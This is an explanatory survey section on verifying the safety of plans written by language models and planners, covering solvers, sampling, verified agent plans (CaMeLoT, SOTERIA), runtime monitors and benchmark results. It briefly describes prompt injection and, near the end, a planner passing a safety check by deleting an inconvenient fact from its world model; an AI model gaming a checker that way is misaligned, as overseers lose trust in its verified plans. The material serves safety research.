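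This rule would not protect the drums. It counts an action as reversible if the robot can restore the earlier state, and the robot can move A back to bay 1. The robot could therefore put A next to B on a wrong assumption. To protect an invariant, the robot has to look before any action that might break it, even a reversible one.

### Lists, diagrams and solvers

The simplest way to represent many states is a list. The checker applies each action to every state on the list and removes duplicates. This is easy to program, and an existing validator can do it by running once per starting state. But the list becomes too long once there are more than about 20 or 30 unknown facts.

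Cimatti and Roveri use *binary decision diagrams* (BDDs) instead. A BDD represents a formula as a network of yes-or-no questions about a state, ending in "in the set" or "not in the set". The network asks the questions in a fixed order and stores identical parts only once. Its size doesn't depend directly on the number of states. In the bomb example, the four starting states need only one question (is the bomb disarmed?), while the two goal states need two.

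The order of the questions can greatly affect the diagram's size. Suppose a store has 20 drums, and each drum's lid is off exactly when its own fan is running. If the question about each lid is followed by the one about its fan, the diagram has 60 question nodes. If all the lid questions come first, it has 3 × 2²⁰ − 3 = 3,145,725, because it needs a separate path for each combination of open and closed lids. Software can often find a good order, but for some formulas the diagram is exponentially large in every order.

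A third method is to describe a failed run as a formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Zhang, Grastien and Scala (2020), in *Computing Superior Counter-Examples for Conformant Planning*, build this formula from three parts: the first state is a possible start, each later state follows from the action before it, and something goes wrong. In their version, "something goes wrong" means a failed precondition or a missed goal. A safety check adds broken constraints. For the original drum plan, with a subscript for the number of actions completed and the goal left out, the parts are:

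- **Start:** in(A, 1)₀ ∧ (in(B, 2)₀ ∨ in(B, 3)₀) ∧ ONE₀
- **Move:** in(A, 1)₁ is false, in(A, 2)₁ is true, and every other fact has the same value as before.
- **Failure:** in(A, 1)₀ is false, or the drums share a bay before or after the move.

The solver finds a solution in which in(B, 2)₀ is true. The values of the variables with subscript 0 give the bad starting state. If there were no solution, the plan would be safe from every starting state.

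The second part applies an action's effects even if its precondition fails, so a reported safety violation may come after an action that could not have been executed. Running the ordinary loop from the solver's starting state shows what fails first. Scala and Grastien also use a solver to check plans whose actions have uncertain effects, in *Non-Deterministic Conformant Planning Using a Counterexample-Guided Incremental Compilation to Classical Planning*.

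### How hard the check is

Checking a fixed plan against all starting states is co-NP-complete. Grastien and Scala (2017), in *Intelligent Belief State Sampling for Conformant Planning*, cite their own proof of this from the same year. As with unordered steps, one bad case is enough to show that a plan fails, but proving that no bad case exists can take exponential time.

*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) notes that checking a plan stays hard even when plan length is restricted, and cites results going back to 1999. Even for an empty plan, the checker has to decide whether the starting formula allows an unsafe state, which can be a difficult logic problem. Uncertain effects can make the check harder. According to *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning*, showing that a fixed plan fails is in NP for a restricted class of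 domains, but in general it is in Σ₂ᵖ, the next complexity class up.

Many everyday checks are much easier. If every action has fixed effects, as the drum moves do, each fact has either its initial value or the value given by the last action that set it. The checker can therefore translate any unsafe condition into an equally short condition on the starting state. If the unknown facts are also independent and the rule only forbids certain pairs of facts, the check is fast no matter how many facts are unknown. It may not be fast when actions have conditional effects, because one unknown fact can then influence many others.

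Solvers also work well on many problems that are hard in theory. Grastien and Scala (2017) broke down the running time for eight problems in their experiments. On the four slowest, the solver took less than 7% of the total time, and most of the rest went into finding plans. On the quicker ones, it took up to 20%, but never more than two seconds.

### What sampling gives up

Testing the plan from a sample of starting states takes less computation. If the plan fails from any of them, it is unsafe, but if it passes from all of them, the other starts remain unchecked. Suppose there are 20 unknown facts and the drums meet from only one of the 1,048,576 possible starts. A thousand random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. The 300 passes suggested for timing errors would only make it likely that fewer than 1% of the starts are bad, which could still be more than 10,000 starts.

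A well-chosen sample can sometimes replace the full set of possible starting states. Grastien and Scala (2018), in *Sampling Strategies for Conformant Planning*, describe an agent that starts at an unknown place on a five-by-five grid and has to reach the centre. If it walks into a wall, it stays where it is. Any plan that works from two opposite corners works from all 25 squares. They call such a sample a *basis*. Every problem has a basis whose size is exponential only in the problem's *width*, roughly the number of unknown facts that can affect a single goal or precondition.

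A basis for reaching the goal may not be enough to check a safety rule. One valid plan on the grid is four steps east, two west, four north and two south. Number the columns and rows from 0, starting in the south-west corner, and suppose the square in column 3, row 2 is dangerous. An agent that follows the plan from the south-west or north-east corner avoids that square, but one that starts in column 0, row 2 walks across it. The safety rule has to be part of the problem, for example as a precondition, before anyone works out the basis.

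Grastien and Scala's planner finds a plan that works for its current sample of starting states, then uses the solver to find a starting state from which the plan fails. It adds that state to the sample and tries again. On one problem with 4,096 possible starting states, it needed only 129 of them. The last solver call covers all 4,096 and finds no failure, which proves that the final plan works.

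### Branching plans for software agents

Language models that use software tools often need branching plans, because they can't know in advance what a tool will return. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks such plans before the agent calls any tool. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in data that an agent reads). In CaMeL, a language model that doesn't see the untrusted data writes the plan as a restricted Python program.

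*CaMeLoT* translates this program into a finite-state system that records which tools the agent has called and whether their inputs come from trusted sources. The model checker nuXmv then tests each rule on every path through the system. One rule for a security team requires an agent to confirm which computer is affected before cutting it off from the network. If a path breaks a rule, nuXmv returns that path, and the language model uses it to repair the plan. This check covers paths that no trial run has taken, unlike the tree of sampled executions in *SENTINEL*.

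The check treats loops as if they could repeat any number of times, including zero. It then covers every real execution, but also some impossible ones, so it can block safe plans. For example, if the confirmation step is inside a loop that always runs at least once, the model may still include a path that skips the loop. Size is another limit, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that model checking becomes intractable as plans get longer and use a larger vocabulary.

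### How SOTERIA verifies a plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) applies symbolic state sets to plans for tool-using agents and also checks the agent while it works. It represents each plan as a *guarded transition system*, a network of plan states connected by arrows. A plan state is a stage of the procedure, not a set of facts about the world. Each arrow can call a tool, and the agent may follow it only when a condition called a guard holds.

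One of their examples is a plan for cancelling a flight reservation. The agent looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was within 24 hours. At each plan state, the verifier keeps a formula for everything that must be true when the agent gets there:

| Plan state | What the formula adds |
|---|---|
| LOOKUP | the reservation number is valid |
| CHECK_AGE | the reservation record is what the lookup tool guarantees |
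| CHECK_RULES | the number of hours is what the time tool guarantees |
| DO_CANCEL | hours ≤ 24 |
| NOT_PERMITTED | hours > 24 |

Following an arrow adds its guard and the guarantees of any tool it calls. If several arrows lead to the same plan state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or", as in the drum plan. It then uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to try to prove three properties:

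- **Tool contracts:** whenever the plan calls a tool, the formula and the guard together imply the tool's precondition.
- **Progress:** the agent can reach every plan state, and at least one guard is true whenever it has to choose. If the second guard above were "hours > 48", the plan would get stuck on a reservation made 30 hours ago.
- **Policy compliance:** every path through the plan satisfies the domain's rules.

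The cancellation plan passes the progress check at CHECK_RULES but breaks a policy rule that requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling, that the customer hasn't taken any of the flights. To check rules like this, the verifier logs each relevant tool call with its inputs, result and position in the sequence. At each end point of the plan, it checks that every cancellation in the log comes after a flight check for the same reservation with a satisfactory result. A single memory bit wouldn't be enough, because checking one reservation doesn't permit the agent to cancel another. In this plan the log contains a cancellation but no flight check, so the verifier rejects the plan.

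The verifier also records which tool results each value came from, so a rule can require, for example, that a refund amount come from the reservation record. The verifier does not accept plans with loops.

When a proof fails, the language model receives an explanation and can revise the plan up to eight times. It can also build plans from smaller procedures that the verifier has already checked. If no version passes completely, the agent uses the one for which the verifier proved the most.

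During execution, the agent sees the plan as a list of remaining steps but can still choose other tools. A program called a runtime monitor checks every proposed tool call against the rules and can block it. If a call is blocked, the agent can use the plan to find another way forward.

### What the SOTERIA experiments found

He and colleagues tested *SOTERIA* on 207 tasks with four models. Fifty tasks involved airline reservations, 114 involved retail orders, and 43 came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other software. They compared *SOTERIA* with an agent without safeguards and with three existing safeguard systems.

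*SOTERIA* had 100% conformance in every test, meaning that no rule was broken in any task. The highest conformance for any alternative was 93%. The next table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed without breaking a rule, first for the best alternative and then for *SOTERIA*.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
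| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The size of these gains is less certain than the table suggests. In five further runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, *SOTERIA* averaged 50.8% and the best alternative 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Those runs allowed *SOTERIA* only three revisions per plan, to save money. Conformance was 100% in all five runs.

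A high conformance score is expected here because the monitor blocks calls using the same rules that determine the score. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The 100% figure shows that the monitor enforced the written rules, but not that those rules covered everything the airline or shop would want.

### Why verified plans were not enough

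He and colleagues tested *SOTERIA* on the 50 airline tasks, adding its parts one at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks with no violation and then the total number of violations.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74% (13) | 54% (27) |
| + plan verification | 80% (10) | 56% (24) |
| + reusable procedures | 80% (12) | 58% (22) |
| + runtime monitor | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |

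Verification alone raised conformance by three tasks for GPT-5.4-mini and one task for Gemini 3 Flash. Such small differences could be due to chance. Almost all of the improvement came with the monitor.

Some violations may have occurred because plans never passed verification. Without reusable procedures, only 38 of GPT-5.4-mini's 60 plans passed. With reusable procedures, 65 of 68 passed, but conformance without the monitor was only 80%, so ten tasks had violations. If about as many plans passed in the run without the monitor, the three or so unverified plans can't explain most of those ten tasks.

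The more likely reason is that the agent didn't follow the plan. The proof covers only the paths in the plan, and a language model can skip a step or call a different tool. For example, it might try to cancel a reservation before checking whether the customer has already flown. The monitor blocks that call and reports the missing check, so the agent can do the check and try again.

*SOTERIA* also has a strict mode that allows only the steps in a fully verified plan, which makes the separate rule monitor unnecessary. But this mode also blocks harmless extra steps. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode can block the lookup because it isn't in the plan.

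A monitor can block a forbidden call, but it can't make the agent carry out a required one. For example, one Toolathlon rule requires the agent to reread a file after writing it. The verifier can establish in advance that every successful path includes this step, while a monitor can only detect at the end that it is missing.

The experiments don't show how well the monitor would do without a plan, because every version in the second table had one. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, another runtime monitor, which received the same rules translated into its own format. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, AgentSpec reached 84% conformance and completed 50% of the tasks without a violation, compared with 100% and 60% for *SOTERIA*. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two monitors rather than from the verified plan.

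## How often executable plans turn out to be unsafe

The share of unsafe plans in published results ranges from 0% to over 90%. Some of that spread comes from differences between models and tasks. The rest comes from which plans researchers include in the total and which test a plan has to pass first.

### How broken plans hide unsafe ones

Suppose two planners each generate 100 plans for drum stores, and the checker tests all of a plan's preconditions before it tests the drum rule.

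| | Planner 1 | Planner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed a precondition | 80 | 10 |
| Executable | 20 | 90 |
| Executable but unsafe | 10 | 18 |
| Unsafe share of all plans | 10% | 18% |
| Unsafe share of executable plans | 50% | 20% |

Planner 1 looks safer if one divides by all 100 plans. But half of the plans it wrote that would run are dangerous, compared with a fifth of Planner 2's. The two rates are related by

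unsafe share of all plans = executable share × unsafe share of executable plans.

The first rate therefore cannot exceed the executable share, and a planner whose plans never run gets a perfect score. If Planner 1 met preconditions more often and its executable share rose from 20% to 80%, its reported violation rate would rise from 10% to 40%, even if its executable plans broke the drum rule just as often as before.

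Dividing by the number of executable plans fixes this, but we still can't tell whether the broken plans would have been safe. If someone repaired the preconditions in Planner 1's other 80 plans, its total number of unsafe plans could be anywhere from 10 to 90. The 20 executable plans may not be typical, because they probably come from the easier problems, where plans are short and have fewer chances to break a rule.

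The checking loop described earlier reveals more violations because it also catches those that come before a plan's first impossible action. Plans with these early violations are worth counting separately, because a robot without a checker would still carry out the unsafe step before reaching the impossible one.

### When training seems to make a model less safe

The results for *SafeGen-LLM* show this effect. Fan and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on 50 new problems in Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. A typical safety rule is that one block must be on the table before another. They tested the model before any additional training, after training on correct example plans, and again after reinforcement learning with rewards from the validator.

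| Stage | Success | Failed precondition | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| After example plans | 66% | 20% | 10% |
| After reinforcement learning | 82% | 8% | 4% |

Safety violations rose from 2% to 10% in the first stage of training. Fan and colleagues warn that the 2% doesn't reflect genuine safety awareness, because most of the untrained model's plans failed before they reached the safety check. Assuming no plans had format errors, only one untrained plan met the preconditions, and it was unsafe. After training on example plans, 5 of 40 such plans were unsafe (12.5%), and after reinforcement learning, 2 of 46 were (4.3%).

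They also trained two other models on four kinds of problem, with 50 test problems of each kind. Adding up their published percentages gives these counts out of 200:

| Model and stage | Got past the preconditions | Unsafe | Share of all 200 | Share of those that got past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, untrained | 8 | 8 | 4.0% | 100% |
| Llama-8B, after example plans | 164 | 13 | 6.5% | 7.9% |
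| Llama-8B, after reinforcement learning | 178 | 4 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 29 | 23 | 11.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, after example plans | 184 | 8 | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, after reinforcement learning | 192 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

For Llama-8B, the two ways of counting disagree about whether the example plans helped. The share of all plans that were unsafe rose from 4.0% to 6.5%, while the share of those that got past the preconditions fell from 100% to 7.9%. (Some plans in that group may not be fully executable, since a plan that breaks a rule early could also contain an impossible action later.)

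All 31 unsafe plans from the two untrained models were for the Grippers domain, in which a robot with two grippers carries objects between rooms. One safety rule for this domain forbids the robot from ever using a particular gripper, for example because it is faulty. The actions' preconditions allow either gripper, so a model that overlooks the rule can easily write a plan that runs but is unsafe.

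The notation of the problem also affected safety. Fan and colleagues had trained Qwen3-14B only on problems in PDDL3. When they gave the fully trained model the same problems in JSON, 192 plans again met the preconditions, but 5 of them were unsafe instead of 1. With problems in ordinary language, 8 of the 176 plans that met the preconditions were unsafe. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a model given an unfamiliar format can still meet the preconditions as often as before while breaking the safety rules more often.

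### Rules that conflict with the obvious plan

*SLoSa* gives the clearest measurement of how often working plans are unsafe. Xu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model only on plans for problems without safety constraints, then tested it on 200 problems that had them. The model reached the goal on 35 problems (17.5%), but 28 of those 35 plans (80%) broke a constraint. The other seven plans (3.5% of the 200) reached the goal without breaking a constraint.

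After training on an equal number of plans for problems with behaviour-changing constraints, the same model produced 119 plans that reached the goal, and one of them (0.8%) broke a constraint. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the smaller gap between the results from this training set and the mixed one could be.

The 80% measures how often a model breaks a rule when the rule conflicts with the obvious plan and the model hasn't been taught to put the rule first. It should not be taken as the rate at which ordinary plans are unsafe. If the constraints in the test problems were also behaviour-changing, a model that ignores them and finds the baseline plan will always fail. In a store where reactive drums are rarely near each other, most plans would satisfy the drum rule by chance. With only 35 plans, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 64% to 90%.

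In a separate comparison on 200 problems, Xu and colleagues gave the task directly to two much larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The table gives percentages of all 200 plans, except in the last column, which counts unsafe plans among the executable ones. "Trained" refers to a model trained with both example plans and reinforcement learning.

| Model | Success | Goal missed | Safety violation | Failed precondition | Format error | Unsafe among executable |
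|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 1 of 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 55.5 | 10.0 | 0 of 69 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 70.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 2.5 | 1 of 145 |
| Llama-8B, untrained | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 25.0 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama-8B, trained | 74.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 0.5 | 0 of 163 |
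| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | 76.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 0 of 155 |

Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 200 plans, 54 were executable, and one of those was unsafe (1.9%). With so few executable plans, the underlying rate could still be as high as 8%. The violation rate across all 200 plans was 0.5%, but the other 146 failed a precondition, and nobody knows how many of them would have been unsafe if their preconditions had held. The rate for all 200 could therefore be anywhere from 0.5% to 73.5%.

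The 54 plans are evidence in favour of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the test's constraints ruled out the obvious plans, the model must usually have taken the written rule into account when it wrote an executable plan. The same applies to Claude Sonnet 5, which had no violations in 69 plans.

Establishing a low rate would take much larger tests. As with the timing tests, ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 executable plans without a violation. If 27% of plans are executable, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, getting that many would take about 1,100 problems.

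### Why the frontier models failed so many preconditions

Xu and colleagues had every model write its plan without any written reasoning first. This makes the comparison uniform, but people using a frontier model for a difficult planning task would normally let it reason.

Reasoning can greatly increase the share of plans that are correct. Huang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 Blocksworld problems, and 92% of its plans were correct with reasoning mode on, compared with 47% with it off. When they added a one-sentence constraint to each problem, the figures fell to 48% with reasoning and 8% without. The older GPT-5.2 solved all of Fan and colleagues' deliberately hard problems, which were different from Huang's, and its long running times suggest that it was reasoning.

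Xu and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not replace safety training on these tasks. Their results support this for models that answer immediately, but don't show that a small trained model would beat GPT-5.6 Sol if the larger model could reason first. They also provide little evidence of how often GPT-5.6 Sol's plans fail in normal use.

### Failures that stop nothing

The checkers in these two studies classify each plan by a single failure. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) instead let the simulation run to the end and recorded every failure. They asked six language models for complete plans for 100 cooking tasks in a symbolic kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. A task took about 27 actions on average.

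They distinguish two kinds of failure. An *immediate failure* would stop the robot at once, usually because an action's precondition doesn't hold, as when the robot tries to pick up an egg while already holding a bowl. A *latent failure* doesn't stop the robot but creates a hazard. For example, a robot slices raw chicken, cooks it, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. It can carry out every action, but the salad is now contaminated. Leaving the stove on is another latent failure.

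The simulator tracks contamination using facts similar to the memory facts used for ordering constraints. When raw meat touches the board, the board becomes contaminated, and so does any food that touches it later. After the last step, the program checks for contaminated, raw or unwashed food and for appliances that are still on. Food that becomes contaminated but is later cooked doesn't count as a failure.

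Because the simulation continues after immediate failures, the published latent rate includes plans that a robot could not have carried out. Subtracting the plans with immediate failures from the plans with any failure gives the number whose only failures were latent:

| Model | Plans with an immediate failure | Plans with a latent failure | Latent failures among plans without an immediate failure |
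|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 56 | 13 of 26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 32 | 17 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 29 | 4 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 48 | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 52 | 1 of 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 46 | 0 of 1 |

GPT-5.4's 100 plans have a latent failure rate of 56% if the simulation continues after errors. The rate would be 13% if the checker stopped at the first immediate failure and divided by all plans. Among plans that a robot could carry out, it is 50%, which is the figure needed to decide whether to run such plans. Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest rate in the middle column, but 25 of its 29 plans with latent failures also had an immediate one.

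Between 20 and 45 of each model's 100 plans had at least one latent failure that no later action could undo, usually contamination. A robot that waits for an error message before replanning would not get one in these cases.

### Making plans executable without making them safe

Lu, Zhang and Zhang also tested GPT-5.4 with ReAct, a method in which the model chooses one action at a time and sees the result before choosing the next. The simulator reported failed preconditions but not latent hazards. They compared this with requesting the whole plan at once, and with a longer prompt instructing the model to predict each step's effects and look for hazards before committing to it.

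| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan at once | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Prompt to predict effects and hazards | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

ReAct almost eliminated immediate failures, but latent failures nearly doubled, and slightly fewer plans were free of any failure. Lu, Zhang and Zhang suggest that the extra actions the model takes while recovering from errors give it more chances to create a hazard. Another possible reason is that a plan that keeps working reaches more situations where something can go wrong.

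They then split the longer prompt into its two parts. Asking GPT-5.4 only to keep track of the state cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures unchanged at 1.13. Asking it only to look for hazards cut latent failures to 0.55 but immediate failures only to 1.57. So a model can get better at avoiding one kind of failure without getting better at avoiding the other.

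The full prompt's advantage is partly due to more reasoning. With the full prompt, GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort, up from low in the basic test, and Claude Opus 4.6 had extra reasoning switched on. Even with these changes, 8 of GPT-5.4's 62 plans without an immediate failure had a latent one, as did 13 of Claude's 65.

*SIMMER* looks for hazards mainly in the final state, so it misses a temporary danger unless the model has a fact that records it. *IS-Bench*, the household robot benchmark, ties each safety condition to a point in the task. Some risks require the robot to act before a particular step, such as cleaning a stained plate before putting an apple on it, while others require it to act afterwards, such as switching off a stove after cooking.

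The benchmark's safe success rate counts only safe runs that reach the goal, so a robot can't score well by giving up early and triggering few of these conditions. Zhan and colleagues, who compare their own work with *IS-Bench*, say its main finding is that agents often fail to control hazards at the right step, even when they reason about safety. They also note that it relies partly on a language model as judge, so its rates are less exact than those of a purely symbolic check.

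### High safety scores and what they include

In *SENTINEL*, Zhan and colleagues had each model write five plans for each of 91 household tasks, with the safety rules in the prompt as LTL formulas. The plans listed intermediate goals, and a search program tested whether some sequence of actions connected each one to the next. The table shows the percentage of plans that reached the task's goal and the percentage that did so safely. The last column shows the share of goal-reaching plans that were unsafe.

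| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it safely | Unsafe among goal-reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.5 | 84.6 | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.1 | 76.3 | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.2 | 34.1 | 0.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.0 | 0.9 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.5 | 1.3 | 92% |

Most of the stronger models rarely wrote a plan that worked but was unsafe, though about one in eight of Gemini 2.5 Flash's successful plans was unsafe. The tasks are less demanding in one respect than those in *SLoSa*, because Zhan and colleagues didn't choose rules specifically to rule out an obvious plan. The check applies to the intermediate goals, so it could miss a danger that arises between two of them. Far fewer trials were safe once a simulated robot had to carry out the actions.

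*SENTINEL* also has a separate "safe" score. Qwen3-14B scores only 38.2% on it, although almost none of its plans that reached the goal were unsafe. The score is probably low because plans that couldn't be executed also count as not safe. Such plans therefore appear to make a model look less safe on this score, whereas they make it look safer on *SLoSa*'s violation rate.

Zhan and colleagues report that putting the rules in the prompt generally makes plans safer. Claude Sonnet 4's safe score rose from 82.2% without rules to 91.2% with LTL rules. The share of its plans that reached the goal also rose, from 77.3% to 85.5%, while the unsafe share of those plans stayed at about 1%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from plans that work more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash's unsafe share also barely changed, from 12.9% without rules to 12.4% with them.

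DeepSeek-V3.1's plans were safer when the prompt included rules. Of its plans that reached the goal, 12.2% were unsafe without any rules in the prompt, 5.4% with the rules in English, and 0.8% with the rules as LTL formulas.

Most of the remaining failures involved conditional prohibitions, which had also been the hardest to translate. However, some models translated ordering constraints correctly and then wrote plans that broke them, so a correct formula from a model is not evidence that its plan will obey the rule.

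### Scores that can't separate the two

Some studies show that constraints make planning harder but don't measure how many plans are unsafe. Adding a one-sentence constraint to each problem cut Gemini 3 Flash's share of correct plans from 98% to 59% in Blocksworld, and from 93% to 57% in a game about finding a coin in a house. Huang and colleagues found drops in every model they tested.

Not all of that loss is due to safety violations. Huang and colleagues write the constraints into the domain and problem files, often as extra preconditions. If the constraint is "do not stack block 1 on block 2", a plan that stacks them that way fails a precondition, and so does a plan that tries to lift a block from the middle of a stack. Other constraints change the initial state or the goal, so a failure may not involve a forbidden state. A few of the constrained problems have no solution, so no plan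 for them can pass the validator.

*Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) has the same difficulty, although its scenarios are about safety. In about 400 household tasks, the robot has to notice and deal with a hidden risk, for example by removing a flammable wrapper before toasting a sandwich. The domain model makes the safety step a precondition of a later action, so a plan that leaves it out counts as not executable.

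OpenAI's o1, the best of the 13 models tested, succeeded in 44.75% of the tasks. The most common error, in 34% of tasks, was a missing step, which could be a forgotten safety measure or an ordinary omission, such as not picking up an object before using it. Almost no plans in these tests would count as executable but unsafe, because the symbolic model treats a broken safety rule as a failed precondition.

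The same study shows why testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests can't replace checking its plans. Llama-3.2-3B refused 99.1% of openly harmful commands and accepted all of the harmless ones, but it produced no successful plans for the tasks with hidden risks.

Researchers could find the missing figure with the two-run method suggested for VAL, checking each plan first against a domain model without the safety preconditions and then against the full model. In the sandwich example, a plan to toast the sandwich in its wrapper would pass the first run, but VAL would report the missing unwrapping step in the second.

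## What to do when the check finds a violation

The simplest response to a violation is to reject the plan. It takes more work to return the violation to the planner for repair, retrain the planner on the checker's verdicts, or build the constraint into planning so that the planner never produces unsafe plans. Rejection and repair deal with only one plan at a time, so the up-front effort of retraining the planner or building in the constraint is worthwhile when the same kind of violation keeps recurring.

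### Rejecting the plan

Rejecting a plan requires only the checker, and it keeps any plan that breaks a written rule from reaching the robot. Xu and colleagues did this with a desktop robot arm and 30 block-stacking problems. The validator rejected 11 plans from their fully trained four-billion-parameter model, even though the model could revise plans after feedback, so the arm never attempted more than a third of the tasks. It completed 14 of the other 19 and failed at five because it placed blocks imprecisely or couldn't reach high enough.

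Another option is to request a new plan. A search program without randomness will return the same plan, but a language model may write a different one. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.6 and three attempts, this is 93.6%. The real figure is usually lower because failures are concentrated on the hard problems.

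Rejecting a plan is harmless only if waiting is harmless. If a robot has already switched on a stove and the check rejects its next plan, the stove stays on. The system then needs a fallback plan, such as switching everything off and calling a person, and someone has to check that plan too.

### Sending the violation back for repair

A repair loop gives the planner a chance to correct its mistake:

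1. The planner writes a plan.
2. The checker simulates it.
3. If the plan fails, a program adds the failure report to the planner's prompt and asks for a new plan.
4. The checker simulates the whole new plan from the initial state. The loop ends when a plan passes or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

After a repair, the checker has to start again from the initial state because the repair can create a new violation. In the A-first drum plan, sending A to bay 3 instead of bay 2 avoids the violation in bay 2, but B's move to bay 3 then puts both drums there.

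Telling a language model only that its plan is "invalid" does little to help it repair the plan. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the failing action and its unsatisfied precondition. A safety violation has no unsatisfied precondition, so the model needs the fuller report described earlier. For the A-first plan, the most useful line in that report is that B has been in bay 2 since the start, because this suggests moving B first. The prompt should also include earlier failed plans so that the model doesn't propose them again.

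The mistake may come earlier in the plan than the violation, so replacing only the steps from the violation onward may not fix it. Suppose drum A's lid may be off during only one period, and a plan takes it off for an inspection, puts it back, and takes it off again to ventilate the drum. The violation appears at the second opening. The repair is to leave the lid off after the inspection until the ventilation is finished, which means changing the step that put it back, even though that step passed the check.

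*EvoPlan* lets the model change any step of a plan. It keeps a population of plans, has the model edit them one at a time, and ranks invalid plans by the share of their actions that run before the first failure. This ranking can mislead, because a plan that fails at the last of four actions scores 3/4, while one that fails at the sixth of ten scores only 5/10.

Sometimes a plan passes the check and then fails during execution, which suggests that the model of the world is wrong. *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses validator feedback to repair the plan and execution failures to repair the model, for example when a robot finds that it can't grasp an object. In simple scenes of the VirtualHome simulator where new object properties kept turning up, *SCOPE* completed 87.6% of the tasks, compared with 58.1% for a method that repaired only the plan.

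This approach needs a safeguard when the checker enforces safety rules. In *SCOPE*, the same model revises both the plan and the world description. A planner that can change both could make the A-first plan pass by deleting the fact that B is in bay 2. After a violation, the planner should be able to change only the plan, and changes to the initial state should require evidence from sensors or a person.

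### How much repair has achieved

SafePilot is a repair loop for language models that control physical systems. Fan and colleagues used it on 50 problems in each of four domains, with Qwen3-14B before and after training the model on safety-constrained problems.

| Qwen3-14B | Success alone | Success with SafePilot | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.0% | 25.0% | 4.13 |
| Trained | 95.5% | 97.5% | 1.16 |

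They conclude that SafePilot can't make up for a weak model. The final success rates support this, but repair added 24 points for the untrained model and only 2 for the trained one, which had few failures left to repair.

With SafePilot, the untrained model solved half of the problems in Blocksworld and Grippers but none in Ferry or Spanner. The types of error in its first plans may explain the difference. In Blocksworld, most of these plans had format errors, and in Grippers, nearly half broke a rule such as the ban on using one gripper. Both mistakes are easy to correct once someone points them out. In Ferry and Spanner, at least 90% of the first plans failed a precondition, which may mean that the model misunderstood how the actions work. This explanation is a guess, because the published results don't show which individual failures SafePilot repaired.

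Some of the gain could come simply from trying again. If the untrained model has a 2% chance of solving a Blocksworld problem on each attempt, five independent attempts would solve at most about 10%. So the feedback probably accounts for most of the 50%, though the 2% estimate is based on a single success.

Xu and colleagues tested SafePilot with Llama-8B on 200 problems, allowing at most three rounds:

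| Llama-8B | Success alone | Success after repair | Average rounds | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.995 | 5,186 |
| After example plans | 62.0% | 68.0% | 1.735 | 2,180 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 77.5% | 1.500 | 1,783 |

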